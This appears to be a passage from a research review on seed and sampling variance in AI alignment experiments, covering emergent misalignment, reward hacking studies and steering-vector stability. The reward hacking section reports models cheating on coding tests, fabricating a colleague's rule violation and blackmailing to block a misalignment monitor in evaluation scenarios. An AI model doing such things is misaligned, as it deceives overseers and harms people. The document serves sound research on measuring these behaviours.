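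Some of this difference may again come from the significance test. A model counts as "safe" if the test found no significant difference, and a noisy test can miss a real one. For example, the last safe point for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base was step 36 of 40. The gap had probably been growing for some time before that and only became large enough to detect in the last four steps.

The contrast between seeds is sharper on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Schreiber and Goldstein describe two learning patterns. In one, the model masters the coding task first and becomes less truthful later, so early stopping works. In the other, truthfulness declines from the beginning and early stopping fails. They found two failures, and in both cases the other seed of the same model followed the first pattern:

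| Model | Seed | Last safe step | Share of coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 100 | 20 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 3 | 5.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100 | 12 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 32 | 93.2% |

These patterns seem to belong to individual runs rather than being fixed properties of the models. A seed that is worse on one measure also need not be worse on all of them. With Llama-3.1-70B, the seed 100 run lost truthfulness earlier but had a smaller gap on the sentence-completion test.

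### Reward hacking and the Frame Colleague test

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the intended task. For example, a model can pass a coding test by making the program exit before the test checks anything. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned such tricks during reinforcement learning also became misaligned on unrelated tests.

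Since outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's models or training environments, a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, repeated the experiment with open models. Golechha, Black and Bloom published the results in March 2026 in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They first trained each model on about 70,000 generated documents describing three tricks, in formats such as blog posts and news articles. After a short stage of ordinary instruction training, they used reinforcement learning on programming problems where the tricks worked. They ran the reinforcement learning stage with two seeds per model.

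A configuration mistake created a second setting, in which the prompt during reinforcement learning also described the tricks. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model behaved badly on four tests.

| Test | Documents only, seed 1 | Documents only, seed 2 | Documents and prompt, seed 1 | Documents and prompt, seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame Colleague | 65% | 39% | 44% | 71% |
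| Monitor Disruption | 4% | 10% | 2% | 3% |
| Questions about the model's alignment | 5.5% | 7.5% | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| Open-ended questions | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 4.4% |

In Frame Colleague, the model is a trading assistant that learns from emails that the company will expand its AI program if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. It can fabricate a violation. In Monitor Disruption, the model can use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system that would detect misalignment.

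Golechha and colleagues don't give the number of transcripts per model. All their Frame Colleague rates are whole percentages, which suggests 100. With 100 transcripts, the difference between 65% and 39% has a standard error of

√(0.65 × 0.35/100 + 0.39 × 0.61/100) ≈ 0.068

or 6.8 points. The 26-point gap is 3.8 times as large, and the 27-point gap in the second setting is 4.0 times its standard error. Sampling alone would produce gaps like these less than once in 5,000 tries. Even with only 30 transcripts per model, both gaps would still be significant.

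The models really did differ, though the seed may not be the only cause. The team picked one saved model from each run by hand, right after reward hacking peaked, and that choice could explain part of the gap. But the two runs in each setting share the earlier training stages, so repeating the whole procedure could produce even larger differences.

If the team had used only one seed, its conclusion about the effect of adding the prompt would have depended on which seed it used. With the prompt added, the Frame Colleague rate fell from 65% to 44% for seed 1 but rose from 39% to 71% for seed 2. Both changes are significant if we count only sampling variance. Averaged over the two seeds, the rate is 52% without the prompt and 57.5% with it, so there is little sign that the prompt matters.

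Frame Colleague is also a single scenario, and a model that often frames its colleague isn't necessarily more misaligned in general. In the documents-only setting, the seed 2 model had a lower rate than the seed 1 model on Frame Colleague but higher rates on the other three tests. Those three differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they don't suggest that the seed 1 model was worse overall.

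### Five runs per condition

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, ran a similar experiment on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with four or five reinforcement learning runs per condition. Their programming problems had incorrect tests, so the model could pass them only by cheating. They tested whether generated documents describing reward hacking as acceptable would keep a model that learns to cheat from becoming misaligned in other ways.

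Training on the documents increased overall misalignment, scored from 0 to 1. Scores were between 0.37 and 0.55 in the four runs that started from a model trained on the documents, and between 0.25 and 0.36 in the five runs without them. With only one run per condition, the difference could therefore have been as small as 0.01 or as large as 0.30.

The error bars in the paper's main chart treat each test result as a separate observation. Jose and Stastny note that this can underestimate the variation between runs, so they also give an analysis with one score per run. Nine scores can be split into groups of four and five in 126 ways. The actual split puts the four highest scores together, which produces the largest possible difference between the groups, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008. This is the lowest p-value the test can give with groups of four and five runs.

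This is much better evidence about the recipe than two seeds with hundreds of answers each. However, the four runs appear to share one document-trained model, so they only show what happens when reinforcement learning is repeated from that model. A second round of document training might have produced a different starting point.

Jose and Stastny also tested inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that cheating is acceptable. Models trained this way still learned to cheat, but they scored about the same on misalignment as models that never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found nearly the opposite with Olmo: the highest rates on Frame Colleague and Monitor Disruption came from runs with such prompts. However, they trained only one model with each of six prompts. When a reader asked about the conflict with Anthropic's results, they agreed that the low rates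 and wide error bars made it hard to draw conclusions. The two studies used different models and training settings, so seeds are not the only possible explanation for the difference. But seeds of the same Olmo model differed by 26 and 27 points, so one run per prompt is too few to rank the prompts.

### A study that found no misalignment

Yudelson and Ivanov reported in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (June 2026) that two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, had learned to cheat without becoming broadly misaligned. They trained the models on a wide range of programming environments with exploitable grading and gave them no documents about the tricks, so the models had to discover them. GPT-OSS-120b often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. On the tests from Anthropic's study, misalignment stayed near zero, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed Monitor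 Disruption, as it had before training.

Yudelson and Ivanov found no misalignment in either model after reinforcement learning, although both became misaligned when fine-tuned on insecure code. They consider several possible explanations, including the greater variety of their environments and the absence of documents. They also say that they may have tried too few seeds. If misalignment appears only in some runs, a team that does one or two runs can easily miss it.

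Seeds are probably not the main reason the two studies' results differ. Golechha and colleagues also found little misalignment in GPT-OSS-120b, and in the setting with documents and a prompt, the trained model scored lower than the untreated one, so the two teams broadly agree on this model. Most of the high rates in the earlier study came from Olmo, which Yudelson and Ivanov didn't train.

Negative results may be more common than the published record suggests. One commenter on the post says that several groups had tried to produce misalignment by teaching models to reward hack, even before Anthropic's paper, and didn't publish because the attempts failed. If that is right, the published experiments overrepresent the models, recipes and seeds that produced misalignment.

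### Experiments in which runs agreed

With some datasets, the effect is so strong that seeds hardly affect the main conclusion. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct and incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. The incorrect advice came in an obvious and a subtle version, and they also used secure and insecure code datasets. They trained three seeds on each dataset, for 78 runs in total. Every incorrect dataset led to misalignment and no correct dataset did. Such a clean division would be very unlikely if seeds often reversed the effect.

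The same paper reports that subtly incorrect advice caused slightly more misalignment on average than obviously incorrect advice. This difference is much smaller, so three seeds in any one field would be weak evidence for it, but repeating the comparison across eight fields strengthens the evidence.

In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, insecure code produced a significant gap in 7 of 23 combinations of model and seed, while reckless medical advice produced one in all twelve models. For most open models, the effect of insecure code is close to the smallest the test can detect, so a modest difference between runs is enough to change whether the result is significant.

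*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* provides the best evidence for stability in a single setup. The generated documents described who prefers which of two ways to build a list in Python, and the test measured how often the model used one of them. Across five repeated runs, that rate ranged from 82% to 88% partway through training and from 82% to 86% at the end.

The five measurements are about as close together as could be expected. At a rate of 84% with about 220 answers per model, sampling alone gives a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so five tests of the same model would typically span nearly 6 points. The data therefore show no variation between runs beyond sampling noise, although with only five runs the true standard deviation between runs could still be as high as about 4 points. Even that would be small compared with the effects of 30 to 60 points that the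 study usually measures.

According to the paper, independent training sets would probably have produced a wider spread, because any two of the five sets used shared 81–84% of their documents. The runs tested the effect of choosing different documents, not of changing the optimizer's seed. On the other hand, the researchers chose this setting because its results had varied the most in earlier experiments.

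The results may also have been stable because the documents discussed the same coding habit that the test measured, so the training data largely determined the outcome. None of Olmo's programming problems involved framing a colleague, which left much more room for runs to differ.

### More questions and smaller gaps

Some differences between runs shrink when the test covers more questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with many different learning-rate schedules, which control how the size of the updates changes during training. They wanted a schedule that taught the model the narrow task just as well but left it better aligned elsewhere. They searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, and recorded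 the largest difference in alignment score.

| Test questions | Score (0–100) | Largest difference with 24 questions | Largest difference with all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General user questions | Harmlessness | 18.8 | 4.1 (200 questions) |
| General user questions | Alignment | 9.9 | 4.1 (200 questions) |
| Questions about harm | Harmlessness | 15.7 | 2.1 (320 questions) |
| Questions about harm | Alignment | 14.4 | 1.5 (320 questions) |

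When measured with 24 questions, one schedule appeared to make the model almost 19 points less harmful, but most of that advantage disappeared with 200 questions.

The number of answers per question stayed at 50 or 100, so the important change was the number of different questions. Even 24 questions gave at least 1,200 answers per run, enough to reduce the sampling error of an average score to about a point. The large differences must therefore have come mainly from how particular runs responded to particular questions. One run might do badly on a question about investing and another on a question about boredom, but these differences largely cancel out over hundreds of questions. Jordan found the same thing in image classifiers, whose accuracies differed much more on a finite test set than they would have on an unlimited one.

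Much of the research on emergent misalignment relies on eight questions, so some of the variation that researchers have seen between seeds on those questions might disappear on a broader test.

Zhang and colleagues varied the schedule, not the seed, so the experiment does not measure seed variation directly. Their measure also ignores every pair in which the better-aligned run had the higher loss. Runs with higher loss were generally better aligned, so overall differences between runs could be larger than the table suggests. The results do show that gaps of 10 to 19 points on a short test can nearly disappear on a longer one.

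### Flaws that every seed shares

Repeating a run with new seeds can't reveal a problem in the dataset, because every run trains on the same flawed data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found such a problem when they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on bad and good financial advice. Throughout training, they tested the model on eight harmless questions, collecting 50 answers to each.

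Initial results suggested that a brief realignment could protect a model against later misalignment. Training on bad advice quickly made the model misaligned, but about 40 examples of good advice reversed this. The model then stayed aligned even after more training on bad advice.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. They rewrote the good dataset so each answer was about as long as its bad counterpart, and repeated the experiment. This time, bad advice made the realigned model misaligned again. The apparent protection had depended on the length of the answers rather than the quality of the advice.

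Training with five seeds on the original dataset would probably have produced similar results, which would have made the wrong explanation look more convincing. The researchers found the error by changing the data while keeping the content of the advice the same. Seeds and data formatting are separate sources of error in an experiment like this, so a small spread between seeds doesn't show how sensitive the result is to formatting.

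## How much steering vectors change with the data they are built from

Some alignment experiments change a model's behavior without training it. The researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Adding a sycophancy vector, for example, should make the model flatter users more, and subtracting it should make it do so less. Building a steering vector often involves no training seed, but the result still depends on chance because a different set of examples gives a different vector.

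### The mean-difference recipe

The usual method, contrastive activation addition, starts from pairs of texts that differ in the target behavior. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example for short-sightedness. A prompt offers (A) $100 after a week or (B) $10 now. One copy of the text ends with the answer B, the short-sighted choice, and the other ends with A. The program runs the model on both copies and records the activations at the answer letter in one chosen layer. In Llama 2-7B-Chat, the model in this study, each recording is a list of 4,096 numbers. The steering vector is the average difference over n pairs:

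v = (1/n) × the sum of (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻) over all n pairs

Here aᵢ⁺ is the recording for the copy of pair i that shows the behavior, and aᵢ⁻ is the recording for the other copy. To steer the model, the program adds λv to the activations of the same layer while the model answers. The number λ is the steering strength.

Once the researcher has chosen the examples, nothing in this calculation is random. It has no starting weights, data order or updates, so repeating it gives the same vector apart from rounding. Drawing a new set of contrast examples is the equivalent of a new training run.

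The training seed is again a source of variation when steering is combined with training. In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) add vectors during fine-tuning and check their supervised results with three seeds. The seed also matters when a researcher extracts a vector from a fine-tuned model, because a second fine-tuning run would produce different activations.

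### Three kinds of variation

For small steering strengths, the change in the model's preference for one answer over another on a prompt x is roughly

λ × (g(x) · v)

where g(x) lists how strongly that preference responds to each of the 4,096 activations. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

Rebuilding the vector from new examples changes v. Moving to another prompt changes g(x), and if g(x) · v becomes negative, the vector pushes the model's behavior on that prompt the wrong way. Even with the same vector and prompt, the model's answers can differ between samples, which is the sampling variance described earlier.

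| What varies | What stays fixed | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The vector | Model, layer, steering strength, test prompts | Draw new contrast examples and build a new vector from each set |
| The effect on different prompts | Vector and steering strength | Test many prompts and record the effect on each one |
| The sampled answers | Vector, steering strength and prompt | Sample several answers to each prompt |

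Rebuilding a steering vector takes much less compute than repeating a training run. Building ten vectors from 100 pairs each takes 2,000 passes through the model and no training.

Many steering studies avoid the variation between sampled answers by measuring the difference between the two answer letters' logits, the model's raw scores before it turns them into probabilities. For a given prompt and vector, that difference is the same every time.

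### How many examples a stable direction needs

Researchers usually compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5 and a dot product of 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions nearly always have a cosine similarity within 0.05 of zero.

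Braun measured how quickly a steering vector's direction stabilizes as the number of examples grows, using 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about behaviors such as seeking power or preferring immediate rewards. For each dataset, Braun built a reference vector from 500 pairs, then built vectors from smaller random subsets of those pairs, with 25 subsets at each size. For most datasets, the average cosine similarity to the reference was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

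Two fresh draws would agree less than this, because every small set in the experiment was part of the reference set. Let s be the variance of the individual differences around their mean, summed over all dimensions and divided by the squared length of the mean. Then, approximately,

similarity of an n-pair vector to the 500-pair reference = √((1 + s/500) / (1 + s/n))

similarity of two vectors from separate sets of n pairs = 1 / (1 + s/n)

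If a dataset just reaches 0.9 with 100 pairs, the first formula gives s ≈ 31. The second then gives 0.76 for two separate sets of 100 pairs, and 0.89 for two separate sets of 250, the number Braun used for the main experiments. The direction is far from random, but a second team that built the vector from its own 100 pairs would get a noticeably different direction.

The length of the vector also depends on the number of pairs. On average, its squared length is 1 + s/n times that of the true mean difference, because noise adds length in every dimension. With s = 31, a vector from ten pairs would be about twice as long as the true mean difference, so the same λ would give a much larger push. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) likewise reports that the raw difference between positive and negative examples shrank as the number of examples grew, while steering improved. Vectors from small datasets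 worked best at low strengths, while vectors from larger datasets kept improving at higher strengths. A team comparing vectors from different draws should therefore scale them to the same length or test each at several strengths.

Some vectors stabilize with far fewer examples. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026), a study of whether models abandon correct medical answers under pressure, vectors built from 10 to 60 examples with four random seeds all had cosine similarities above 0.99. If the sets were independent, s must have been around 0.1 or less, so the individual differences were almost parallel. Braun also found that when each example began with an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, vectors from only ten pairs exceeded 0.95 on most datasets, probably because the same instruction appears in every pair and contributes the same difference each time.

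*CircuitSteer* (2026) is more informative about behavior because it redrew the contrast examples and measured the effect of each vector. Its method for building vectors is more elaborate than taking the mean difference. Vectors from two draws had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy. They reduced toxicity by 0.175 (standard deviation 0.011) and sycophancy by 0.073 (standard deviation 0.003). Both reductions are large compared with their standard deviations, but two draws give only a very rough estimate of that spread.

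Redrawing examples from one pool doesn't test whether the pool itself is unusual. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) built vectors for the same cue from different collections of questions. On one model, vectors from two collections and from the pooled data had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.91 with one another, while a vector from another collection matched none of them. That vector came from a very early layer, so the mismatch may be due to the layer rather than the questions.

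### Why a stable direction can have an unstable effect

Cosine similarity weights all directions equally, but the model's answer is more sensitive to some directions than to others. If two vectors have a similarity of 0.95, each still has a component perpendicular to the other that is about 30% of its length. This component can change the effect a lot if g(x) is large in that direction, but won't change it at all if g(x) is zero there.

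Braun compared seven prompt formats that varied in whether the text included an instruction, worked examples or the answer letter. Vectors for the same behavior had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 across formats, yet their average effects were similar, and no format was clearly best. The formats whose vectors settled after ten pairs didn't steer better than the others; a vector can converge quickly on a direction that is only partly related to the behavior.

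Datasets that were easy to steer on average with one format were usually easy to steer with another, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of formats. The correlations across individual prompts were much more mixed, and some were negative.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that, in a linear approximation, infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect, because any component that doesn't affect the output can be added to a vector without changing the behavior. They compared mean-difference vectors with vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which activations vary most. Across five traits and two models, the cosine similarities between the two kinds of vector ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. The behavioral differences were small, at most about 0.25 standard deviations, although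 two of the ten comparisons exceeded the 0.2 limit they had set for equivalence.

The mathematical point is sound, but the experiment is weaker evidence. Two vectors that barely affect the model will also seem equivalent, so the comparison is convincing only where each vector clearly changes behavior relative to no steering. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the −0.54 is less striking than it looks. A team that wants to know whether an effect is stable has to measure the effect of each rebuilt vector, since cosine similarity can understate or overstate how similar the vectors' effects are.

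### Prompts that move the wrong way

Early steering studies mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to examine how these effects vary between prompts. They built one vector for each of 40 datasets and tested it on held-out prompts at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each prompt, they fitted a line to the difference in logits between the two answers against steering strength. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the intended behavior.

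Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half the prompts had negative slopes. The answer format caused part of this variation. Tan and colleagues had balanced the examples so that the target answer was A as often as B, and Yes as often as No. Even so, some vectors worked better when the target answer was B, and others when it was A. These biases explained much of the variation in some datasets but little in others.

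Differences between datasets were more consistent. Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama-2-7B also tended to be easy in Qwen-1.5-14B, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Vectors usually kept working on prompts with added instructions, though less well on average.

Later work has confirmed the problem and partly explained it. Braun found that about a third of prompts overall moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% on the best dataset to 50% on the worst, and that better training prompts didn't fix this. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that steering failed on about a quarter of prompts at standard strengths. Much stronger steering did shift them, but often made the answers incoherent or off-topic. That quarter includes prompts that hardly moved, so the lower figure isn't evidence of an improvement over Braun's result.

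The contrast examples can help predict which vectors will work. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six newer models on 38 datasets. They calculated a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the squared length of the mean difference by the combined variance of the positive and negative activations. This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with the average steering effect, which accounts for about 58% of the variance across datasets and layers. If the two activations in a pair vary independently, the ratio equals 1/s, so it also determines how fast a vector settles.

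*What Can We Actually Steer?* concluded the opposite, that the separation between positive and negative examples predicts steering success poorly. Raw separation may predict poorly because noise inflates it in small samples. Bhattarai and Alhanai instead compare separation with noise. Their ratio also predicts only a dataset's average effect, not which prompts will move the wrong way.

Changing the answer format can remove the steering effect. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), the standardized effect was 4.94 with the original answers and about zero when the answers were reversed. The five seeds in the analysis were used only to generate random vectors for comparison, so the resulting standard deviations (0.10 to 0.20) don't show how much the effect would vary with new contrast examples.

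### Whether fine-tuning seeds change the same internal features

Researchers also look inside fine-tuned models for the cause of a behavioral shift. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a learned dictionary. Many features have a recognizable meaning, such as sarcasm or medical language.

In one preliminary check, a researcher fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model with three seeds each and listed the 200 features that changed most in each run. All three runs shared 145 of the 200 features for Llama and 158 for Qwen. Three random lists of 200 from a dictionary of 10,000 features would typically share none. For Llama, the shared features included all ten that the researcher had earlier linked to misalignment. For Qwen, only five of the ten appeared in all three runs, though nine appeared in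 at least two. The cut-off at 200 partly explains why some features were missing from some lists, because 93–100% of the top 100 features in one run were among the top 200 in another.

This is good evidence that the seed doesn't determine which features change. It doesn't show that the features change by the same amount or that the models misbehave equally often. Some of the shared features may also reflect the topic or format of the training data, which was the same in every run.

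Changing the dataset is a harder test. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that removing one direction from a model's activations cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from models trained on other data cut their misalignment by 90% and 78%. But all these models started from the same released checkpoint, so the direction might not recur in models with different pretraining.

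*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that, even within one base model, misalignment directions from code datasets had low or even negative cosine similarity to those from datasets of advice and general chat. Among the advice and chat datasets, the directions matched earlier work, which had reported similarities mostly above 0.8 between different datasets. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice increased the model's misalignment.

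The dictionary of features also depends on its own training seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data with different seeds. With dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. The three-seed check on fine-tuned models avoided this problem by comparing features within a fixed dictionary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the recurring features carry most of the useful information. The others tend to lie in the same region of activation space each time, but the autoencoder divides that region differently.

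Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, found a similar mixture of stability and change on a smaller scale. They trained autoencoders with only 16 features on the differences between contrasting examples, to split a steering vector into separate concepts. Language-model judges then named the features and discarded unclear or duplicate ones. They repeated the procedure with a second seed for two models, two layers and two datasets. The same broad concepts appeared again, such as cell signaling and disease for medical text, or hacking and misinformation for unsafe answers. But the number of features the judges kept rose from 36 to 43 in total, and from four to six for medical text in one layer of Qwen. Some of that change may come from the judges, whose answers vary between runs.

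## When some runs show a behavior and others do not

A standard deviation describes runs well when their scores scatter around one typical value, as Fraser and colleagues' harmfulness scores did. In other experiments, some runs show a behavior strongly while others from the same recipe hardly show it, so an average describes neither group.

### An average that no run produced

Suppose a team trains ten models with the same recipe, and the models give misaligned answers to 2%, 3%, 1%, 4%, 2%, 3%, 62%, 58%, 65% and 60% of the test questions. The team's paper reports the mean and standard deviation as 26% ± 30 points.

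No model has a rate near the mean of 26%. The range within one standard deviation of the mean runs from −4% to 56%, which includes impossible negative rates and excludes all four badly misaligned models. From these figures, a reader would think the recipe makes models moderately misaligned, with a lot of noise. It would be more accurate to report that four of the ten runs became misaligned, at an average rate of 61%, and that the other six stayed below 5%.

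In *Below the Noise Floor*, Sumit, Haque and Sadeque (2026) trained LoRA adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose the right software function for a healthcare request, partly by imitating a larger model. Three seeds of one recipe scored 86.5%, 83.8% and 0.9%, which the main results table gives as 57.1 ± 48.7. For 107 of the 111 test requests, the model that scored 0.9% wrote out some reasoning and then stopped before naming a function.

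Another of their recipes is harder to interpret. Its five seeds scored 82.0%, 81.1%, 62.2%, 48.7% and 31.5%. Sumit and colleagues count scores below 55% as collapses and call the outcome bimodal (two-peaked), but these scores could also come from one very wide distribution. Raising the cut-off to 65% would give three collapses instead of two. In the invented example, any cut-off between 5% and 57% gives four misaligned runs out of ten, which is a good sign that the groups are real.

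Three scores are too few to show whether runs fall into separate groups. Even if all three come from a single normal distribution, one of the two gaps between neighboring scores will be at least ten times the other about 16% of the time. The low run among the three Greek models of Kirouane and Petrocheilos may therefore be an occasional collapse, as they suspect, or just an outlier. Reading a model's outputs can help more than looking at its score. For example, the healthcare model at 0.9% had a distinctive fault that was easy to see in its answers.

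### Hundreds of seeds for each model size

Seeing the shape of a distribution takes many more runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the standard design for language models, from random weights on two tasks. One was adding two numbers, with up to 35 digits in training and 40 in the test. The other was counting upward from one number to another, with sequences of up to 30 numbers in training and 60 in the test. They used 200 seeds at each model size for addition and 250 for counting.

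The smallest addition models all failed on the longer sums. At many larger sizes, the scores formed two peaks, one low and one high, and changing only the seed could move a model from one to the other.

Zhao and colleagues use this to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Suppose a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores 0%, and larger models succeed more often:

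| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| Medium | 45% | 41% | 0% |
| Large | 55% | 50% | 90% |
| Very large | 70% | 63% | 90% |

The share of successful runs rises steadily with model size, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 90% between "medium" and "large". A researcher who trains one model of each size will see only scores of 0% or 90%, and is likely to report a threshold at whichever size first scores 90%.

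The addition models followed this pattern. Their most common score jumped at a particular size, while the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. The main exception was the step from two layers to three, where highly successful runs suddenly appeared. There can therefore be a real minimum size, but it may be well below the size at which most runs succeed.

An average can also move in a misleading direction. As the counting models got wider, the runs that succeeded kept getting better, but average accuracy fell before it rose again because fewer runs succeeded at the widths where it dipped.

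A similar mistake is possible in alignment experiments. If the share of misaligned runs grows gradually with the amount of harmful training data, a team that trains one model per amount may report a tipping point that doesn't exist.

### Whether the scoring creates the groups

Scores can split into two groups just because of how researchers compute them. For example, researchers may count an addition as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each of 40 digits right 90% of the time, independently, will get the whole sum right about 1% of the time, while a model with 99% accuracy per digit will get it right about 67% of the time. A modest difference in per-digit accuracy between runs can look like the difference between failure and success.

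Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with loss-based measures, which have no such cut-off, and still found separate groups. Their best evidence comes from a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random ones, then continued training on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with 80 runs for each mixture.

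When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most models scored near 0% because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, one group stayed near 0% and another scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher. In the 10% mixture, even the distribution of loss on exam questions across models had more than one peak (p < 0.001 on Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of values lies from the closest single-peaked distribution). The distribution of training loss had a single smooth peak, so it did not reveal the two groups.

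The experiment shows that a pretrained model can end up in either of two groups, but not how often ordinary fine-tuning runs split this way. Replacing whole layers with random weights disturbs a model much more than a new LoRA seed does, since a new adapter initially leaves the model's behavior unchanged.

### A sudden change in attention

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for the cause of such jumps. Attention is the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight. These weights are the head's attention pattern.

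They studied Pythia models in the same five sizes as the PolyPythias runs, up to 410 million parameters, again with ten initializations each and checkpoints from throughout pretraining. In one test, the model had to complete a repeated sequence by predicting 9 after the digits 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8. They counted an ability as present once the model gave the correct token the highest probability.

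At the smaller sizes, some runs still failed this test after the full 143,000 training steps. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs passed, but they learned the task at different steps. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

In the runs Baherwani and colleagues examined closely, the probability of the correct token stayed low for a long time and then jumped between two neighboring checkpoints. Attention patterns changed at the same time. In the repetition task, one head came to focus on the previous token and another on the token to copy. To test whether these changes caused the jump, they inserted the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. This alone recovered most of the improvement, so the attention patterns were the main thing the earlier model lacked.

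Each of these tests used a single prompt, and the researchers picked the 16 heads that helped most on that prompt. Different prompts for the same ability became solvable at different steps, although the important heads overlapped more than expected by chance. The abilities were also simple. Nobody knows whether misalignment depends on a few internal changes like these, but if it does, some runs should show it strongly and others not at all.

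### Late runs and failed runs

Runs may also split into two groups because some learn the same behavior later than others. With the larger Pythia models, all ten runs eventually learned the repeated sequence, but someone who stopped them when only some had learned it would have counted the rest as failures.

This has misled researchers before. In a task called question formation, a model turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question. The grammatical rule moves the main "does" to the front. A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" All the training questions fit both rules, while the test questions fit only the grammatical one. Earlier studies reported test accuracies below 20% and concluded that transformers don't learn the grammatical rule.

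Those studies stopped training once accuracy leveled off on familiar kinds of sentence. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) kept training for 300,000 steps, with ten seeds for each number of layers. With a suitable number of layers, average accuracy reached about 80%, and several seeds were nearly perfect. Very shallow and very deep models still mostly failed, so stopping too early was only part of the problem.

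The same objection applies to some of the results of Zhao and colleagues. They trained until the models had converged on the training data, stopping the addition runs after at most 30,000 steps and the counting runs after 10,000. But the question-formation results show that performance on unfamiliar inputs can improve long after convergence, so some of the failed runs may just have been slow. Slowness is a harder explanation to defend for their own question-formation runs, which they trained for 600,000 steps, twice as long as Murty and colleagues did. The six-layer models still split, with most seeds at 100% and some at 0%.

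### Measurements that separate slow runs from failures

The most direct check is to keep training. The share of runs that show the behavior should keep rising toward 100% if the runs differ only in how fast they learn it, and level off if some have settled on a different solution. This works only if the learning rate is still high enough to change the model, and many recipes reduce it almost to zero by the planned end of training.

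Saved checkpoints can show whether a run has settled. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained models on question formation with 50 seeds and tested them every 2,000 steps. For each run they calculated the total variation:

total variation = average of |accuracy at this checkpoint − accuracy at the previous one|

A run that stays at 0% has a total variation of zero. One that goes from 10% to 80%, then 20%, then 90% has changes of 70, 60 and 70 points, so its total variation is the average, 67. Runs with low total variation ended at either 0% or 100%, which suggests that they had settled on one rule. Scores in other runs kept swinging, so the final score depended on when training stopped, and counting such a run as either a success or a failure would be a mistake.

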